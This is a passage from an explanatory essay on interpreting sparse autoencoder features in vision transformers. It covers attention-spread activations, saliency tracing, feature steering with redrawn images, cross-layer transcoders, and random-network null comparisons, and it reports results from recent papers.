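Each tile in the atlas shows an average, which may not correspond to any photograph. If half the photographs in a cell give two units activations of 4 and 0, and the other half give them 0 and 4, the tile shows an image for 2 and 2, a combination that none of the photographs produced. Distances on the map also aren't proportional to differences in activation, because no flat layout can preserve all the distances between lists of hundreds of numbers. The atlas therefore fails Tufte's proportionality principle even when every tile is in a sensible place.

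## Sparse autoencoder features: where a feature fires and what causes it

Gorton found the missing curve detectors by studying sparse autoencoder directions instead of single neurons. Many researchers now do the same with vision transformers, whose single neurons are even more likely than those in convolutional networks to respond to several unrelated things. The usual picture of a sparse autoencoder feature shows real photographs with the active patches highlighted, and it can suggest the wrong cause for the activation even when the photographs and activation values are correct.

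### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network. It takes the list of activations for one patch at one layer, rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero, and tries to reconstruct the original from the longer list. Each position in the long list is a feature, and each feature has a direction that the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction when the feature is active. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the original list and $\mathbf{z}$ the long one,

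$$\mathbf{z} = \max\big(0,\ W_e(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b}_1)\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_d\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

where training sets the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ to minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k z_k$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Suppose a patch has only two activations, both equal to 2, and there are three features whose directions have length 1: one along each activation and one along the diagonal between them. The first two features could together reconstruct the patch exactly with values of 2 each, for a penalty of 4λ. The diagonal feature could do so alone with a value of 2.83, for a penalty of 2.83λ, so training favours it. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few values of $\mathbf{z}$.

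Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, even if the network spreads it over many neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides some evidence for this. The team mixed displays of features and neurons, 640 per layer, and rated how interpretable each was without knowing which kind they were looking at. Sixteen people from outside the field also rated displays. Both groups found features clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer, though features in the middle layers were harder to describe than those at either end. These ratings measure how easily people can think of a description, and Colin and colleagues found that people can be most confident about the features they understand least.

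### The usual display

To interpret a feature, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of images, picks the few that activate the feature most strongly and highlights the patches where it is active. This sometimes works very well. For example, one feature in the first layer of a vision transformer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A viewer would be unlikely to work that out from the whole photograph without the highlighted patch.

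Tufte would probably approve of showing real examples, which contain nothing added by a regulariser. But showing only the top images can lead viewers to assume that weaker responses look similar. A single optimised image has the same problem, and in both cases the remedy is to show photographs from across the activation range.

The highlighting can mislead viewers in a less familiar way, even when it is accurate. Its colours can be exactly proportional to the feature's activations, which the researcher measures directly, whereas a saliency method has to estimate its values. But a viewer who sees a highlighted patch will naturally assume that the feature responds to what is in that patch, and in a vision transformer this may be false.

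A feature can fire on a patch that doesn't contain what caused it, because self-attention lets patches exchange information. Each patch starts with a list of numbers describing its own pixels. Attention then adds a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on their contents. A patch of bare floor can receive information about a face on one side of the picture and an object on the other. A feature in a later layer that responds to the combination may then be most active on the floor, even though neither the face nor the object is there.

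Vision transformers often have a class token too, an extra list of numbers that gathers information from the whole image and usually determines the label. This token has no position in the image, so there is no patch to highlight when a feature fires on it.

### Tracing a feature back to the image

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, looked for features that were active in one part of an image because of something elsewhere in it. They trained autoencoders on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that learned to match images with text. Their method, CaFE, applies a saliency method to a feature instead of a label. It traces the feature's activation back through the autoencoder and the network to the patches of the original image. They mainly used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention.

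One feature seemed to detect an open mouth, but the new maps suggested that it also depended on eyes and a nose, so the researchers called it "roaring face". Another, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background. The maps traced this activity to spilled pills, and the feature was active only when a frowning face also appeared in the picture.

Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the only features active away from their apparent cause belonged to the class token. The share of such features then rose to a peak of about 14 percent at layer 22. Even in that layer, the usual display therefore locates most features adequately, but it does not show which features are the exceptions. These judgements were subjective, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and they also depended on the saliency maps being right.

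The researchers tested the maps with a deletion test in reverse. They started with a blank image, added patches in order of their scores and measured how much of the feature's activation returned, so a larger area under the curve is better. Patches chosen by CaFE restored the activation faster than patches chosen by where the feature was active, with a small advantage even for ordinary localised features. AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and a version of SHAP. The paper plots these results but does not give the areas in its text, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

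This test shows that certain patches are enough to activate the feature, which is not quite the claim in the "roaring face" example. To show that the feature needs eyes, one would cover the eyes in an otherwise intact photograph and check whether the activation falls. The test also uses a mostly blank image, which is unlike anything in the training data. The same mismatch caused problems in the deletion tests on breast scans.

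The same group has since become more cautious. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) renamed the method from "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation". They describe the insertion test as "a proxy for measuring attributional sufficiency" and say the maps "generally" outperform the activation ranking.

Their new examples include a feature they call "Three". Its most active patches seem arbitrary, but the maps highlight three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. These photographs are a good reason to suspect a feature for the number three, which would be remarkable. Adding a fourth object to the first photograph would be a simple check.

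### Turning a feature up and redrawing the photograph

Even a correct location can leave a feature's meaning unclear, because one spot has many properties. A feature that fires on a highlighted wing might be responding to its colour, its texture or the density of its markings. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (November 2026) show two features with nearly identical top photographs and highlighted regions. One seems to represent whether a pattern is present, and the other how dense it is.

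Their method changes the feature and draws the result. If a feature with direction $\mathbf{w}$ has activation $z$ at a patch, they replace the patch's list $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,\mathbf{w}$$

so $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing and $\gamma = 3$ triples it. They change only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation. A separate network, trained to reconstruct images from patch activations, then redraws the photograph. The top photographs for one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, which left open whether it responded to the tail's colour, its pose or the bird being in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter.

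Gu and colleagues tested whether these redrawings help anyone predict a feature's behaviour. They gave various kinds of evidence about 1,000 features to GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, and asked which of two new photographs would excite the feature more. Guessing would score 50 percent. These are the accuracies for features from the vision network DINOv3:

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
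|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top photographs and redrawings | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Redrawings helped with birds and cars, but adding photographs that barely activate the feature helped much more. On those three collections, these low-activation photographs raised accuracy by about 6 to 7 points over the top photographs alone, and redrawings then added 1 to 2 points. Low-activation photographs are also much easier to produce, because ranking photographs to find the top ones also identifies the bottom ones. Some of their benefit may come from ruling out the wrong answer, as in the experiments that Colin and colleagues criticised. The evaluator was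 an AI model, so people might benefit differently.

Like a learned prior in feature visualisation, the redrawing network may add things that usually accompany the property the feature represents. Gu and colleagues checked whether features responded in the intended direction. Patch features did so only 64.4 percent of the time, and class token features, which they changed by adjusting a combination of patch features, did so 87.0 percent of the time. They regard the imperfect agreement as a limitation of current autoencoders and redrawing networks. Until agreement improves, each redrawing should come with the feature's activation before and after the change.

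### Which layer contributed

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one layer without showing how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates part of the computation. Each layer of a vision transformer has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and then a step called an MLP, which processes each patch separately. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained a sparse substitute for the MLPs. It reconstructs the MLP output of layer $j$ from the sparse features of that layer and all earlier ones:

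$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j = \sum_{i \le j} \mathbf{z}_i\,W^{i\to j}$$

The layers' contributions add up exactly to the reconstruction, so one can calculate each layer's share. For patches, most of the contribution came from the layer itself, while for the class token it was spread across many layers.

The transcoder's usefulness depends on how well it replaces the original. On a 100-label version of ImageNet, one of the networks had an accuracy of 80.42 percent. Applying the transcoder in every layer, but only to the class token, gave 80.86 percent. Applying it to all the patches as well reduced accuracy to 68.90 percent, because errors in the early layers accumulated.

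Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested the shares by removing contributions to the last layer. On the same images, removing the top-ranked layer's contribution reduced accuracy from 80.54 to 74.94 percent, while keeping only the top four of the 12 contributions left it at 80.56 percent. They conclude that a few layers dominate and that the scores identify them. The results on the other two collections support this less strongly. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 59.68 percent without the top layer and 59.96 percent with only the top four, both below the full reconstruction's 61.31 percent. On COCO, neither change made much difference.

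The method can't solve the problem of the pills and the floor because it doesn't change the attention steps. It estimates which layer contributed to a representation, while CaFE estimates which part of the image did.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

All these methods depend on the assumption that a readable feature reflects something the network learned. Researchers tested a similar assumption for saliency maps by randomising the network's weights, and they have now done the same for sparse autoencoders, mostly on language models.

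In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature from the text that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. In many settings, descriptions of features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, particularly for the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

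The control suggests that readable features can arise without training the network, because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and such a feature is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. A feature active on a single word has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random models stayed simple, so training made a difference that the usual score missed. The researchers say that autoencoders may still find features a network has learned, and they mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

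In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language models intact. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at isolating a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact without disturbing others.

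This is less damaging than it sounds, because the best-performing version could still learn a good deal. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction that meets this condition can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In one of the models, where directions have 2,304 components, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still surprisingly high for random directions.

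Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features and the fourth recovered 43 percent, although all four reconstructed the data about equally well. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

These numbers may not apply to vision, but the explanation probably does. An untrained vision transformer should give similar activations to patches with similar colours, so an autoencoder could find a feature for green patches before the network had learned anything. Zimmermann and colleagues' program gave above-chance scores to units in a random network for much the same reason. The blind ratings don't rule this out, because the features and neurons rated all came from trained networks.

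### The case for a null comparison

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

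The paper proposes running an interpretability method on $B$ networks that lack the relevant knowledge, such as copies with random weights. If $n$ of these score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, this gives 1/21, or 0.048. For a feature display, the score could be how accurately people predict the feature's response to new photographs.

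The paper's demonstration uses the language model BERT. At every layer, simple classifiers trained on BERT's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was labelling words by part of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the codes for individual words.

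According to the paper, these checks need not take much computation, because methods applied to a finished network don't require retraining it, and several of the comparisons take no more computation than running the network once. Sparse autoencoders take more, because each random network needs its own autoencoder. Those in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours each to train, so training 20 would occupy one processor for ten days. That is reasonable for a study that interprets thousands of features, but not for a quick look at one.

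Beating random networks would show that training produced the feature, but a researcher could still describe it wrongly. A deeper concern in the paper is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. The curve detectors are a possible example, since researchers have variously described them as ten neurons, as a larger set of directions and as one continuous loop.

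### The reply from people who use these features

Vision researchers who use sparse autoencoders often present features as hypotheses. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation to be understandable, testable in a controlled experiment and precise enough for someone to change the model's behaviour. By that standard, the photographs only suggest what to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, and exempts exploratory work from its demands.

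There is also evidence that features capture more of a vision transformer's computation than neurons do. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* selected the features that seemed most important for a label, replaced the rest with their typical values and measured how much of the label's score remained. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the selected features preserved 94.1 percent of the score, compared with 61.4 percent for neurons chosen in the same way and 30.2 percent for features chosen at random. The random selection is a useful null comparison for the choice of features, but it doesn't test whether people described the features correctly.

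The researchers also used features to reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading cues, with a person choosing which features to edit. Anyone can check such an edit by measuring the classifier's accuracy on new photographs, so its value doesn't depend on having described the feature correctly. But a successful edit is weak evidence that the network uses that feature as a unit, because random directions worked well for editing facts in a language model.
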